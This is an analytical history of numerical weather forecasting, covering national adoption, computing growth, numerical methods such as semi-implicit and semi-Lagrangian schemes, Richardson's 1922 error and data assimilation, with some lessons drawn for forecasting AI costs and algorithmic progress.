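In Yang's tables, the year a country's weather service gained regular use of a computer and the year it began daily computer forecasts have a correlation of 0.83. That is high, but it doesn't prove much, partly because there are only five countries. And a weather service can hardly run daily computer forecasts before it has regular use of a computer, so countries that got computers late would tend to start forecasting late even if each waited a random number of years. A better test is to check how long each country waited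 after it got a computer, and whether something else explains when it got one.

Japan is the best case for Yang's explanation. Shigekata Syono's group at Tokyo University, which included Kanzaburo Gambo, was publishing on numerical forecasting in 1950. The group had ideas and talent, and was the first to apply a single-layer model to typhoon tracks, but it lacked money. Its largest grant came from a newspaper, and it did its calculations on an electromechanical relay machine, which was far slower than an electronic computer. Japan's weather service got an IBM 704 in 1959 and began operational forecasts the same year.

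Canada's dates fit just as well, but for a different reason. The leaders of its forecasting centre did not believe in the method. A research director, Michael Kwizak, kept pressing for staff and equipment, and the centre had to buy time on an aircraft manufacturer's computer until it got its own in 1963. The leaders' doubts were part of the reason the computer came late. If they had changed their minds sooner, both dates might have been earlier, even though the correlation suggests that the computer was the cause.

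Two Swedish organisations began computer forecasting seven years apart on the same machine, so access to a computer cannot explain the gap. The machine, BESK, was the fastest computer in the world when it began running in 1953, according to *Calling computers names in Swedish*, a short piece in *Physics Today*. It belonged to a state computing board, and anyone who wanted to run daily forecasts on it had to pay for the time. Carl-Gustaf Rossby first approached the civilian weather service, whose leaders thought such experimental work should stay in the universities. He then tried the air force's weather centre. Its head, Oskar Herlin, felt that conventional next-day forecasts had stopped improving, and the cost was small next to a military budget. The air force had its forecasts in 1954. The civilian service started its own in 1961, the year Bengtsson and colleagues give for the start of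 its long-term programme.

The sources give different reasons why Britain waited more than six years after getting its own computer to launch computer forecasts. In his memoir, *The Meteorological Office*, Mason writes that the Mercury was far too slow to finish a forecast before the weather arrived, and that this became possible only in July 1965 with a KDF9 computer about 100 times faster. Martin-Nielsen reports that full-scale trials in 1960 and 1961 also found the Mercury too slow, as well as too unreliable. Mason's explanation is somewhat more credible because he had good reason to present the launch as the result of his own boldness, yet he gives much of the credit to a computer that arrived before he did.

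But whether a computer is too slow depends on the model. The British model followed three levels of the atmosphere because Reginald Sutcliffe, who directed research at the Office, preferred an approach that included the contrast between warm and cold air. The historian Anders Persson, quoted by Yang, observes that centres that ruled out the single-layer model from the start were bound to overtax their computers. By Shuman's count, the American single-layer forecast for the whole Northern Hemisphere took about 60 million machine instructions. Mason puts the Mercury's speed at 3,000 operations a second and Martin-Nielsen at 30,000. If one operation is roughly one instruction, the Mercury would have finished the American forecast in between half an hour and five and a half hours, soon enough to be useful in either case. This estimate is rough, because the Mercury's small memory would have forced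 the British to cover a smaller area or move data in and out of memory, and breakdowns would have added delays. But it suggests that the Office could have issued simpler forecasts years before 1965.

The forecasts might not have been good enough. Yang doubts that a single-layer model suited Atlantic weather, yet the Swedish air force used one to forecast for the North Atlantic. Like the Americans, the British seem to have bet that a more realistic model would be worth the extra computing. The Americans dropped theirs after it failed in daily use, but the British kept theirs and waited for a faster computer.

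Scepticism inside the Office did not help. In 1960 Sutcliffe wrote that he was "rather pleased" to report that numerical forecasting was not yet a great success. For much of the 1950s, the sceptics had been right about the forecasts. The Office's annual report for 1951–52 stated that there was no evidence that a computer would do as well as a conventional forecaster, and the American results of 1955 supported that view. By 1960 the American evidence had begun to suggest otherwise, but one of Sutcliffe's colleagues was still insisting that nothing could replace a forecaster's experience.

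Mason's staff wanted at least six to twelve more months, so without him the launch would probably have come in 1966 or a little later. That gain was real but small compared with the whole delay. He also could not make forecasters trust the result. In 1967 the Office's annual report noted that some of them still treated the computer forecast as a "second opinion" and constantly compared it with their own. Martin-Nielsen finds that such dissent had all but disappeared by the 1970s. If the change is judged by whether forecasters relied on the new method instead of the old one, it was still under way in Britain more than a year after the press conference.

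## Estimating what faster computers contributed

A weather service can use a faster computer to finish the same forecast sooner or to run a more demanding forecast in the same time. Finishing sooner stopped mattering much within a few years of the ENIAC forecasts. Since then, weather services have put nearly all their extra computing power into more demanding forecasts.

### The 1950 forecast on later machines

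Several people have rerun the 1950 calculation on newer machines, so we can compare the computing time for the same forecast. Platzman arranged with IBM to repeat one of the forecasts on a desktop computer during a lecture of about an hour, and the run finished before the lecture ended. Lynch and Lynch (2008), in *Forecasts by PHONIAC*, moved Peter Lynch's laptop program to a Nokia mobile phone. The phone's computed heights were within a centimetre of the laptop's.

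| Machine | Date | Time for a one-day forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1950 | About 24 hours, with card handling | Charney and colleagues |
| Princeton computer | 1952 | 5 minutes | Charney's 1955 address, in Lynch |
| IBM 5110 desktop | Late 1970s | About an hour | Lynch |
| Sony laptop | By 2008 | 0.03 seconds (main loop only) | Lynch |
| Nokia 6300 phone | 2008 | Under a second (main loop only) | Lynch and Lynch |

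The five-minute figure fits what the group had expected. In 1950 Charney and colleagues estimated that the Princeton computer would need about half an hour on a grid twice as dense. If they meant half the spacing, a forecast would require about eight times as much computation, for reasons explained below, so five minutes would become 40.

Most of that first speed-up of almost 300-fold came from more memory. ENIAC had spent only a small part of its 24 hours on arithmetic. The Princeton computer could store its intermediate results, so it didn't need the punched cards ENIAC had used.

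Electricity use gives a rough idea of how far the cost fell. ENIAC drew about 140 kilowatts, so a 24-hour run would have used some 3,400 kilowatt-hours. The phone drew about 1.5 watts for less than a second, using roughly one eight-billionth as much energy.

By 1955 a faster computer could no longer make the forecast arrive much earlier. *50+ Years of NWP* (DiMego, 2010), a history by a modeller at the US centre, gives the joint unit's timetable for the three-layer forecast from the 15:00 observations. The computer started at 21:00, after six hours spent collecting and preparing the observations, and finished at 22:30. An infinitely fast computer would therefore have cut the forecasters' wait of seven and a half hours by only one and a half.

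### What a finer grid costs

A model can't represent weather systems that are small compared with the spacing of its grid, and it distorts those that are only a little larger. Charney's group blamed the coarse grid for much of its failure on 5 January. Moving the grid points closer together helps, but the amount of computation grows faster than the number of points because the time step has to shrink too.

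In the simplest schemes, the computer calculates each new value from the old values at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information can therefore travel only one grid interval per step. If a real wave travels further than that in the same time, the calculation misses something that affects the answer, and the errors can grow at every step. To avoid this, the time step must satisfy

*c* × Δ*t* ÷ Δ*x* ≤ 1,

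where *c* is the speed of the fastest wave that the equations allow, Δ*t* is the time step and Δ*x* is the grid spacing. The mathematicians Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy published this limit in 1928.

Gravity waves travel at 300 metres a second and cross a 9-kilometre interval in 30 seconds, so a simple scheme on such a grid could take steps of at most 30 seconds. The practical limit is often shorter. The spacing of ENIAC's grid shrank from 736 kilometres at the North Pole to 494 kilometres at 20° north, and a gravity wave crosses the shorter distance in 27 minutes. Waves that cross the grid diagonally reduce the limit to about 19 minutes, not far from the "15 minutes or less" that Charney's group estimated. Without gravity waves, the fastest motion is the wind, and a wind of 40 metres a second takes more than three hours to cross the same distance, which is roughly why the group could use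 three-hour steps.

The amount of work in a forecast is proportional to

points east–west × points north–south × levels × time steps.

Halving the horizontal spacing doubles the number of grid points in each horizontal direction and also doubles the number of time steps, so the computation increases by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the number of levels also doubles, the factor is 16. Modellers have found methods that relax the time-step limit, but a finer grid still requires much more computation.

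Weather models now use much finer grids than they did in the 1960s. In 1966 the US centre introduced a model with a spacing of 381 kilometres and six layers, using a fuller set of equations that included gravity waves. ECMWF's global model reached a spacing of 9 kilometres in 2016, according to Thompson, Ge and Manso's *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), and it has 137 levels, according to Lynch.

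1. The spacing is about 42 times finer. Over the same area this means 42 times as many points in each direction and 42 times as many steps, or about 76,000 times the work.
2. There are about 23 times as many levels, which brings the total to 1.7 million.
3. The older model covered only the Northern Hemisphere. Covering the whole globe takes the total to at least 2 million.

The next goal requires a similarly large increase in computation. Modellers would like a spacing of 1 kilometre, with 200 levels and 100 variables, to represent mountain ranges properly. Going from 9 kilometres to 1 multiplies the work by 729, and the extra levels raise that to about 1,060. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate of 2,000, which leaves a factor of about two for the extra variables.

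### Where the computing power went

The figures below come from several sources, including *Our History* by the National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), the successor to the National Meteorological Center. The figures mix instructions with arithmetic operations, and peak speeds with sustained ones, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Date | Service | Computer | Operations per second | Source |
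|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | United States | IBM 701 | 1,000 peak, 300 sustained | NCEP |
| 1966 | United States | CDC 6600 | 3 million | DiMego |
| Late 1970s | ECMWF | Cray-1 | 250 million peak | Lynch and Lynch |
| 2002 | United States | IBM, 704 processors | 1.8 trillion | NCEP |
| 2005 | United States | IBM, 1,408 processors | 5.7 trillion | NCEP |
| 2016 | ECMWF | Cray XC30, about 160,000 processors | Over 200 trillion sustained | Lynch |

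The American figure grew by a factor of 5.7 billion between 1955 and 2005, or about 57 percent a year. Thompson and colleagues put the growth from 1956 to 2017 at nearly a trillion-fold, which is about the same annual rate.

Much of the later machines' speed comes from having more processors. *Climbing down Charney's ladder*, an article on computing in climate science, reports that the speed of arithmetic on chips has stalled. Extra processors can divide up the grid points, but they can't work on the time steps in parallel, because each step starts from the result of the one before. A finer grid needs more time steps, so the forecast is harder to finish on time even with plenty of processors.

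**Resolution.** ECMWF's computer in 2016 was about 67 million times as fast as the one the American weather service used in 1966. The finer grid, extra levels and global coverage would account for a factor of at least 2 million, leaving a factor of no more than about 33 for everything else. Forecasting ten days ahead instead of 36 hours would account for a factor of nearly seven within that 33. The comparison is crude because it involves two different services and ignores the methods that allow longer time steps, but it suggests that resolution took the largest share of the added computing power.

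**Physical detail.** In the early years, less of the added computing power went into finer spacing. By DiMego's account, the main American model for the Northern Hemisphere kept a spacing of 381 kilometres from 1957 to 1978, through several generations of computer. The centre used the new machines to run more layers (three in 1962 and six in 1966) and the fuller equations. From 1971 it also ran a model with half the spacing, but only over North America, where its users were. Later upgrades improved the treatment of the land surface and clouds.

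**Ensembles.** Small errors in the initial conditions can grow into large errors in the forecast, and forecasters can't tell from a single forecast when this will happen. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 35 of 50 forecasts predict rain in a town, forecasters can estimate the chance of rain at roughly 70 percent, provided the ensemble represents the uncertainty well.

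Running a model 50 times takes 50 times as much computing as running it once, so weather services usually run ensembles on a coarser grid. The US centre's first global ensemble, introduced in 1992, had three members at about half the resolution of the main model. By the rule above, each needed about an eighth as much computing as the main forecast, so the three together added less than half to the total. DiMego counts 17 members in 1994, 45 in 2004 and 84 by 2007. ECMWF's ensemble in 2016 also ran at half the resolution of its main forecast, so its 50 members needed about as much computing as six main forecasts.

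Developers also need computing time to test the next model. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the US centre's staff could run only small jobs of up to a minute during the day and had to leave everything else until night. In Route Fifty's *Weather computer zooms in* (2000), Louis Uccellini of the National Weather Service says that "we had completely filled up the old computer with operational runs". ECMWF, by contrast, used only about 20 percent of its machine for its daily forecasts, according to DiMego. A service with that much spare computing time can try many more versions of a model before choosing one.

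### How much better the forecasts became

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure what all this computing bought. They took the average error in American forecasts of maximum and minimum temperature and compared it with the capacity of the weather service's computers. For forecasts three days ahead, the error fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. The line that best fits their data is

error in °F = 5.0 − 0.33 × log₁₀(computing power),

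with computing power in billions of operations per second. Each tenfold increase in computing power goes with an error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit (0.2 °C) smaller, so an improvement of one degree takes a thousandfold increase. The figures for forecasts four to seven days ahead are similar. Useful forecast range tells much the same story, since it has grown by only about a day per decade while computing power has grown nearly a hundredfold.

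In their data, variation in computing power explains, in the statistical sense, between 73 and 94 percent of the variation in forecast error. These percentages don't measure how much of the improvement computers caused. Computing power grew so steadily that a straight line through its logarithm accounts for 98 percent of its variation over time, so the calendar year would have predicted the forecast errors nearly as well. So would anything else that improved steadily over the same decades, such as satellite coverage or the methods for using observations.

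A common way to address this problem is to compare changes instead of levels, and ask whether forecasts improved most in the years when computing power jumped. When Thompson and colleagues did this, the improvement in three-day forecasts associated with a tenfold increase in computing power shrank from 0.33 to 0.21 of a degree, but remained statistically significant. They found no significant link for forecasts four to seven days ahead. They reasonably point out that the test is harsh, because modellers may need several years to take advantage of a new machine. With only 17 to 21 yearly changes, it could also easily miss a real effect.

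Their main argument for causation relies on tests that weather services run before buying a computer, rather than on the statistics. To see whether the computer would help, a service might let a forecast that must normally finish in one hour run for two. Such tests are good evidence that more computing improves forecasts when everything else stays the same. They don't show that a third of a degree per tenfold increase is the right figure, because everything else changed too over the years. Their second argument is that nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines without being convinced that they worked. This is weaker evidence, since buyers can be wrong about how much they are getting.

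DiMego's history supports the view that slow computers often held forecasting back. In 1962–65, the US centre had new models in development that were "awaiting bigger computers to run them on", and the fuller equations went into service in 1966, the year it bought the CDC 6600. He lists other projects waiting for a new machine between 1966 and 1982, and again in the early 1990s. But he also remarks that ECMWF had twice the people and twice the computing power of its American counterpart, with less than half as many tasks. If ECMWF's forecasts were better, that comparison would not show how much the computer contributed.

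Faster computers were probably necessary for most of the improvement, but their separate contribution is unknown and may not have a definite size, because the gains from faster computers and better observations don't simply add up. A finer grid improves forecasts more when observations are good enough to fill it in, and a new satellite improves them more when a computer can process its data in time.

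### The price of an old result and the price of the best one

ECMWF's Cray-1 used about 115 kilowatts, slightly less than ENIAC had used almost thirty years earlier, but could do roughly 700,000 times as much arithmetic. The centre used that capacity to make better forecasts. About thirty years later, the Nokia phone had nearly the same peak speed as the Cray-1, by Lynch and Lynch's estimate, and used 1.5 watts. By then the weather services had moved on to machines thousands of times faster. The power needed to produce any particular forecast had therefore fallen enormously, but the best forecast of the day still took a lot of power.

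AI forecasters need to distinguish the same two prices. The *fixed-performance cost* is the lowest price at which any available AI model reaches a given score or completes a given task. The *frontier cost* is the price of running the best model of the day, and it can rise while the fixed-performance cost falls. Weather services' computer budgets alone would have given no sign that numerical forecasting was getting cheaper, yet someone who looked only at the phone would have expected those budgets to disappear.

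Whether spending eventually falls depends partly on whether users reach a point where better performance is no longer worth paying for. In Thompson and colleagues' data on computer chess, the cost of the hardware peaked in 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and then fell. Weather forecasting has no such point, because a more accurate forecast is nearly always valuable to someone. Some uses of inference-time reasoning do have one. Once a system prepares a tax return correctly, the firm has little reason to pay for more reasoning, so the fixed-performance cost is the one to forecast. But a firm that uses AI to outbid its rivals may keep paying for the best model available, however cheap last year's model becomes.

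The old result must also still be useful by the time it is easy to compute. A mobile phone could run the 1950 forecast in 2008, but by then nobody needed a single-layer forecast on a 736-kilometre grid, because much better ones were available.

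## Estimating what better numerical methods contributed

Extra computing power helps only if the calculation gives a sensible answer. Richardson's hand calculation of 1922, the first serious attempt at a numerical forecast, went wrong because of its starting data and the way he used them. A faster machine repeating the same steps would have made the same error.

### Richardson's error

Richardson spent about two years, between 1916 and 1918, working out his example in France, between trips carrying the wounded as an ambulance driver. According to *Richardson's forecast*, a chapter of Peter Lynch's book, the whole forecast consisted of twenty numbers. Ten were changes in pressure, temperature and moisture above a point near Munich, and the other ten were changes in the motion of the air above a point 200 kilometres to the north. Richardson did every calculation twice to catch mistakes.

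One of the twenty numbers Richardson calculated became notorious because it showed surface pressure near Munich rising by 145 hectopascals in six hours. Normal pressure at sea level is only about 1,013 hectopascals, and the barometer was nearly steady that day, 20 May 1910. Richardson called the result a "glaring error" and blamed the wind observations.

That was partly right. The pressure at the ground is the weight of the air above it, so it rises when more air flows into the column than out. Both flows are large and nearly cancel, so a small error in either causes a large error in the difference. Lynch estimates that a 10 percent error in the wind can make the calculated change in pressure about a hundred times too large. Max Margules had warned of this problem in 1904 and, according to Lynch, concluded that trying to forecast the weather was immoral.

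But correcting the winds alone would not have been enough, because they also have to fit the pressures. In the real atmosphere, the push from high pressure towards low nearly cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation on the moving air. Richardson's data lacked this balance. Without it, the equations produce gravity waves, which make the pressure rise and fall quickly.

In "Weather Prediction by Numerical Process", a chapter named after Richardson's book, Lynch compares Richardson's mistake to forecasting the tide from a single ocean wave. If a wave is lifting the water by one metre a second, anyone who assumes that the rise will continue for six hours will predict a tide more than 21 kilometres high. Richardson likewise calculated how fast the pressure was changing at one moment and multiplied by the 21,600 seconds in six hours. The rate was possible for a short time. Observers have recorded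 a fall about twice as fast, 4 hectopascals in five minutes, during an intense local storm.

Lynch later wrote a program that follows Richardson's method closely and ran it on the same data. He then ran it again after passing the data through a digital filter, which removes fast oscillations and keeps slow changes. The table gives the pressure changes over six hours, in hectopascals.

| Height | Richardson, by hand | Lynch, same data | Lynch, balanced data |
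|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8 km | 48.3 | 48.5 | −0.2 |
| 7.2 km | 77.0 | 76.7 | −2.6 |
| 4.2 km | 103.2 | 102.1 | −3.0 |
| 2.0 km | 126.5 | 124.5 | −3.1 |
| Surface | 145.1 | 145.4 | −0.9 |

The second run reproduces Richardson's error almost exactly, which rules out slips in his arithmetic as the cause. The third gives a surface pressure change close to the observed one. Lynch concludes that the method was sound, and this is convincing for the calculation of the rates of change. The runs don't show that Richardson could have made skilful forecasts, since a forecast of no change would have done just as well on such a quiet day. He also could not have continued the forecast in six-hour steps, which were far beyond the time-step limit.

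More computing could have made up for some of the imbalance. Lynch points out that if Richardson had taken many short time steps, the forecast would have been noisy but its average values reasonable. That would have required far more arithmetic than he could do by hand.

### Leaving out the fast waves

When the Princeton project began in 1946, its members first planned to use equations much like Richardson's. Lynch describes two obstacles: gravity waves would have forced them to take very short time steps, and nobody could calculate the net inflow of air accurately from the observations.

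Charney's simplified equations dealt with both problems. They assume that the wind stays close to balance with the pressure, so the wind can be calculated from a pressure map, without separately measured winds that might conflict with it. Gravity waves require an imbalance, so they cannot arise. Meteorologists call this filtering the equations. Filtering allowed longer time steps on ENIAC than the fuller equations would have. It also removed the cause of Richardson's error, a benefit that can't be expressed as a saving in computing time.

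Filtering made the equations less realistic. Balance is a good approximation for large weather systems but a poor one for many smaller ones that matter to forecasters. The simplified equations also work poorly near the equator, because they calculate the wind by dividing by the planetary vorticity *f*, which approaches zero there. Charney knew that filtering could only be a temporary solution. In 1951 he wrote that the outlook for numerical forecasting "would indeed be dismal" if these equations set the limit of attainable accuracy.

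### The return to the primitive equations

Meteorologists call the fuller set the primitive equations. They are the exact laws of motion with one simplification, that the pressure at any height equals the weight of the air above. Karl-Heinz Hinkelmann, a German meteorologist, was convinced from the start that these were the right equations, and in 1951 he published a study of how to choose starting data to keep the noise down. A few years later, Charney's *The Use of the Primitive Equations of Motion in Numerical Prediction* showed, in a computed example, that a suitable relationship between the starting wind and pressure prevented the noise.

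Germany's weather service was the first to use the primitive equations in daily forecasting, in 1966, and the American centre followed that June. Lynch reports that the American forecasts improved immediately, with the S1 score for one-day forecasts at 500 millibars falling by about five points. That equals ten percentage points of skill on Shuman's scale, on which his 36-hour forecasts took twenty years to gain about thirty. But the new model also had twice as many layers as the 1962 model and ran on a much faster computer, so the improvement was not all due to the new equations.

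Modellers disagreed about what mattered most. According to Lynch, the Canadian modeller André Robert considered the return to the primitive equations the key development in numerical weather prediction. Shuman, who headed the American centre, wrote in 1977 that progress had been "paced by advances in computer power". They could both be right about 1966. To use the equations, the American centre needed the basic remedy for the noise as well as a computer that could run them in time. The remedy had been known for about ten years, and the centre adopted the equations once it had the computer.

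### Four techniques

**Initialisation** slightly adjusts the wind and pressure in the starting data so that they fit together, as Lynch's filter did for Richardson's data, and leaves the equations unchanged. It is separate from estimating the starting state from observations. For years many centres used a technique called nonlinear normal mode initialisation, which the lecture slides *Digital Filter Initialization* describe as satisfactory but limited. Initialisation alone doesn't allow longer time steps, because the equations still permit fast waves, which require short steps. It improved Richardson's result from 145 hectopascals to −0.9 but saved no computing time.

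**Semi-implicit time steps**, which Robert introduced in 1969, average the old and new values for the terms that produce fast-moving gravity waves, whereas an ordinary, explicit scheme calculates each new value from old values only. The averaging slows these waves enough that they no longer make the calculation unstable. Because the new values are still unknown, though, the computer has to solve a set of linked equations covering the whole grid at every step.

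A little trigonometry shows why this does so little harm to the weather. Suppose a wave should advance by an angle θ during one step, where a full cycle is 2π. In the simplest version of the scheme, it advances by

2 × arctan(θ ÷ 2),

which is always less than half a cycle. With a 30-minute step, a gravity wave with a period of 20 minutes should go through one and a half cycles. In the calculation it goes through only 0.43 of a cycle, as if its period were 69 minutes. A weather pattern with a period of four days is slowed by only about a hundredth of one percent. The scheme badly distorts the waves that forecasters don't care about and barely touches the ones they do.

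Robert (1982), in *A Semi-Lagrangian and Semi-Implicit Numerical Integration Scheme for the Primitive Meteorological Equations*, writes that on a grid with 200-kilometre spacing, an explicit scheme needs time steps of about 5 minutes, while a semi-implicit one can take 30-minute steps. Váňa, Diamantakis and colleagues (2017), in *Local Semi-Implicit Scheme*, give a typical gain of a factor of five. Modellers had been using very short steps to keep the calculation stable, and the extra accuracy was of almost no use to them. Robert calculated that the errors due to the explicit time step were 700 times smaller than those due to the grid spacing, which left plenty of room for longer steps.

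**The spectral transform** changes how the computer represents the atmosphere. A spectral model describes the pressure or wind as a sum of wave patterns covering the globe, much as one can describe a musical sound as a sum of pure tones, and it stores the strength of each pattern. It can then calculate slopes exactly from a formula, where a grid-point model has to estimate them from neighbouring values. It also makes the semi-implicit scheme much cheaper. The operation ∇², which links every point on a grid to its neighbours, only multiplies each pattern by a known number:

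∇²*Y* = −*n*(*n* + 1)/*a*² × *Y*,

where *Y* is the pattern, *n* is larger for finer patterns and *a* is the Earth's radius. The large set of linked equations therefore separates into many small ones that a computer can solve quickly.

The model still needs grid values to calculate processes such as clouds and radiation, so it converts between patterns and grid points at every step (the "transform"). The saving from the spectral method is hard to separate from that of the semi-implicit scheme, but ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2003) reports that one refinement of its spectral model's grid improved efficiency by about 25 percent. The refined grid has fewer points near the poles, where lines of longitude converge.

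**Semi-Lagrangian transport** changes how the model moves air, heat and moisture with the wind. For each grid point, the computer works out where the air arriving there at the end of a time step started. That starting point usually lies between grid points, so the computer estimates the value there from the surrounding points and carries it to the destination. Air can then cross several grid intervals in one time step without making the calculation unstable.

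Robert combined this technique with semi-implicit steps, which allowed him to lengthen the time step on his 200-kilometre grid from 5 minutes to about two hours. He tested it on only two 48-hour forecasts with a single-layer model, and wrote that the real test would be a complete model with many levels. ECMWF had such a model using the combined method in service about ten years later. Machenhauer (1994), in *MPI Workshop on Semi-Lagrangian Methods*, reports that the ECMWF model's 15-minute step was five times as long as the previous transport method would have allowed at that resolution. The previous model was already semi-implicit, so this gain multiplied the earlier one, giving a combined factor of 25, about the same as Robert found.

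Semi-Lagrangian methods could be more accurate than the older method even with longer steps. Harold Ritchie, another Canadian modeller, told Machenhauer's workshop about a test in which a smooth, hill-shaped pattern travels once around a circle on the globe and should return unchanged. For a pattern 2,500 kilometres across, the older method had an error of 48 percent with steps of an hour and a half, while two semi-Lagrangian versions had errors of 15 and 10 percent with six-hour steps. All three methods did well for a pattern four times as wide.

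The technique tends to smooth out fine detail because it estimates values between grid points, and it can let the total mass of the air drift slightly during a run. Machenhauer considered the drift a possible problem for long climate simulations but less of one for weather forecasts.

### How much time a longer step saves

According to ECMWF's figures, a 15-minute time step is five times as long as the old one, so the old one would have been 3 minutes.

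1. A ten-day forecast covers 14,400 minutes, so it takes 4,800 steps of 3 minutes or 960 steps of 15 minutes.
2. Each new step involves more work, because the computer has to trace the air back and estimate values between grid points. Machenhauer puts the overall gain in efficiency at about four, which implies that a new step cost about 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 times as much as an old one.
3. The new forecast therefore costs as much as 960 × 1.25 = 1,200 old steps, a quarter of the original 4,800. A run that would have taken eight hours takes two.

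The general rule is

saving = increase in step length ÷ increase in cost per step.

In *The semi-Lagrangian technique in atmospheric modelling*, Diamantakis credits the semi-Lagrangian method with a larger gain from the same upgrade, a factor of six. The figures may differ because the upgrade also included, according to ECMWF's documentation, the thinner grid, transforms that needed less computation and a better-organised program. If the semi-Lagrangian method gave a factor of 4 and the grid 1.25, together they gave a factor of 5, and the other changes need to contribute only a further factor of 1.2 to reach six. The factor of six is therefore probably right for the whole upgrade and too high for the semi-Lagrangian method alone.

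### Why the gains multiply

The time a forecast takes is

number of operations ÷ operations per second.

A better algorithm reduces the first number and a faster computer raises the second, so their gains multiply. In 1991, ECMWF wanted to halve the horizontal spacing of its model and increase the number of levels from 19 to 31. *The semi-Lagrangian semi-implicit time stepping scheme in the ECMWF model IFS* (Diamantakis, 2026) reports that this required at least 12 times the available computing power, and that the centre could afford only four times as much. (The rule from the previous section gives 8 × 31 ÷ 19, or about 13.) Making the model run six times faster brought the combined gain to 4 × 6 = 24, which was more than enough.

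With the faster computer alone, the centre would have had only a third of the computing power it needed. If its computing power had grown by 57 percent a year, as the American weather service's did, it would have had to wait almost two and a half more years. The time saved is often the most useful measure of what an algorithm contributed. It is also easier to defend than a percentage share of the credit, because neither the factor of four nor the factor of six would have been enough without the other.

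Over the longer run, semi-implicit and semi-Lagrangian methods together made the time step about 25 times as long. After the extra work per step, this might have reduced the computing needed by a factor of roughly 20. Computers improving at 57 percent a year take between six and seven years to gain that much. The longer steps also lower the earlier estimate of how much more computing finer grids, more levels and global coverage needed between 1966 and 2016, from 2 million times as much to about 100,000 times. That left much more of the 67-million-fold increase in computing power for longer forecasts and more physical detail.

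But how much an algorithm helps can depend on the size of the problem. Machenhauer expected the semi-Lagrangian method to help less in a climate model with a coarse grid, because the calculations of other physical processes also limit the time step. As an invented example, suppose those calculations allow steps of up to 30 minutes, and each step with the new method takes 1.25 times as much computation as with the old transport method. If the old method allows 20-minute steps on a coarse grid, the new one makes them 1.5 times as long and cuts total computation by a factor of only 1.2. On a grid five times finer, the old method allows 4-minute steps, so the new steps are 7.5 times as long and total computation falls by a factor of six.

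The same algorithm therefore contributes a factor of 1.2 on a problem an old computer could handle and a factor of 6 on one that only a new computer makes possible. A researcher who tests it on the old problem will credit most of the progress to hardware, while one who tests it on the new problem will credit much more to the algorithm, and both measurements would be correct. Researchers measuring algorithmic progress in AI face the same difficulty.

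### What a cost trend can miss

Semi-implicit and semi-Lagrangian methods reduced the computer time needed for forecasts that modellers could already make. A yearly record of the time needed for the same forecast would have shown these savings as sudden drops. With enough drops, and with computers getting faster in between, the record would look fairly smooth, and it would be reasonable to extend it a few years ahead.

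Initialisation and filtering made a different kind of contribution, because they made an approach work that had been giving nonsense. In 1922, no amount of computing would have produced a good forecast from Richardson's procedure, with his data and his single six-hour step. Nobody could therefore have predicted when the problem would be solved by extrapolating a decline in the amount of computing needed. The date depended on when someone understood the imbalance and found a way around it.

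The same difference appears when an AI model attempts a task repeatedly. Raising the probability that one attempt succeeds from 5 to 10 percent cuts the number of attempts needed for a 90 percent chance of at least one success from 45 to 22, which roughly halves the cost. If the probability is zero, no number of attempts is enough, so there is no fixed-performance cost to reduce. A new training method that raises the probability from zero to 5 percent makes success possible and gives the task a fixed-performance cost for the first time.

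A very small probability of success is hard to distinguish from zero in practice. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will fail all of 100 attempts about 99 percent of the time. Some apparent breakthroughs may therefore be gradual improvements that the tests were too small to detect. A forecaster can check for this by asking whether anyone has obtained the result even once, at any price, and how many attempts it took. A costly demonstration of inference-time reasoning meets this test and gives the forecaster a first price to start from. The price trend for other results is a poor guide to when a capability that nobody has demonstrated will arrive.

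## Finding the missing inputs in observations and data assimilation

The ENIAC group took its starting values from maps that people had already drawn by hand. This was good enough for four old cases, but a service that forecasts twice a day has to turn raw reports into starting values within hours. (An AI demonstration leaves out similar work if the developers chose the documents that the system read.)

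The Stockholm group automated its data handling early. Bengtsson (1999), in *From short-range barotropic modelling to extended-range global weather prediction*, writes that its system decoded the balloon soundings, computed the starting map and drew the finished charts. The whole process eventually took just under two hours, including 20 to 25 minutes for the forecast itself. Most of the time went on steps that the ENIAC experiment had not needed to automate.

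### Too few observations

Automation was not enough, because there are too few observations to determine the state of the atmosphere. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) put the global models of the time at about half a billion grid points and the observations they used at about ten million a day. That is about one observation a day for every 50 grid points, and the model needs several quantities at each point. Weather services received far more observations, but each forecast used only 5 to 10 percent of the satellite data, which held most of the information.

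Mathematicians call such a problem underdetermined, meaning that many different states fit the same observations. If a satellite shows only that two layers of air have an average temperature of −10 degrees, they could both be at −10, or one could be at −5 and the other at −15. A faster computer wouldn't help forecasters work out which is right. They need another source of information, and the best one they have is the previous forecast.

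Some of the gaps are also in regions where errors can affect forecasts far away. Bauer and colleagues describe a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014, which they traced to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast and held that region close to what actually happened, about half of the error over Europe disappeared, which shows that an error there can reach Europe within six days. It doesn't prove that better observations there would have halved the error, because holding the region in place also removed any mistakes the model made there during the forecast.

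### How errors in the starting state grow

In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a small computer model of the weather using numbers from a printout, which gave them to three decimal places, while the computer had been using six. The new run followed the old one for a while, then drifted away until, within two simulated months, the two had nothing in common. Lorenz concluded that unstable systems like the atmosphere have a finite limit of predictability, which varies with their state.

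Bengtsson's calculations use an error variance (the average of the squared errors) that doubles every 1.25 days. The typical error, its square root, then doubles every two and a half days. An error of 10 metres in the height of the 500-millibar surface would become 20 metres after two and a half days, 40 after five, 80 after seven and a half and 160 after ten. By then the forecast would be useless. Figures in Simmons and Hollingsworth (2001), in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, imply that two maps picked at random from the same northern winter differ by about 144 metres. (Real errors grow more slowly as they approach that level.)

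If the starting error were halved to 5 metres, the error would reach each of these figures two and a half days later. Gaining ten days would require cutting the original starting error to one-sixteenth, and that estimate is optimistic because very small errors tend to grow faster. Bauer and colleagues put the limit for accurate forecasts of high-impact weather at about one to two weeks.

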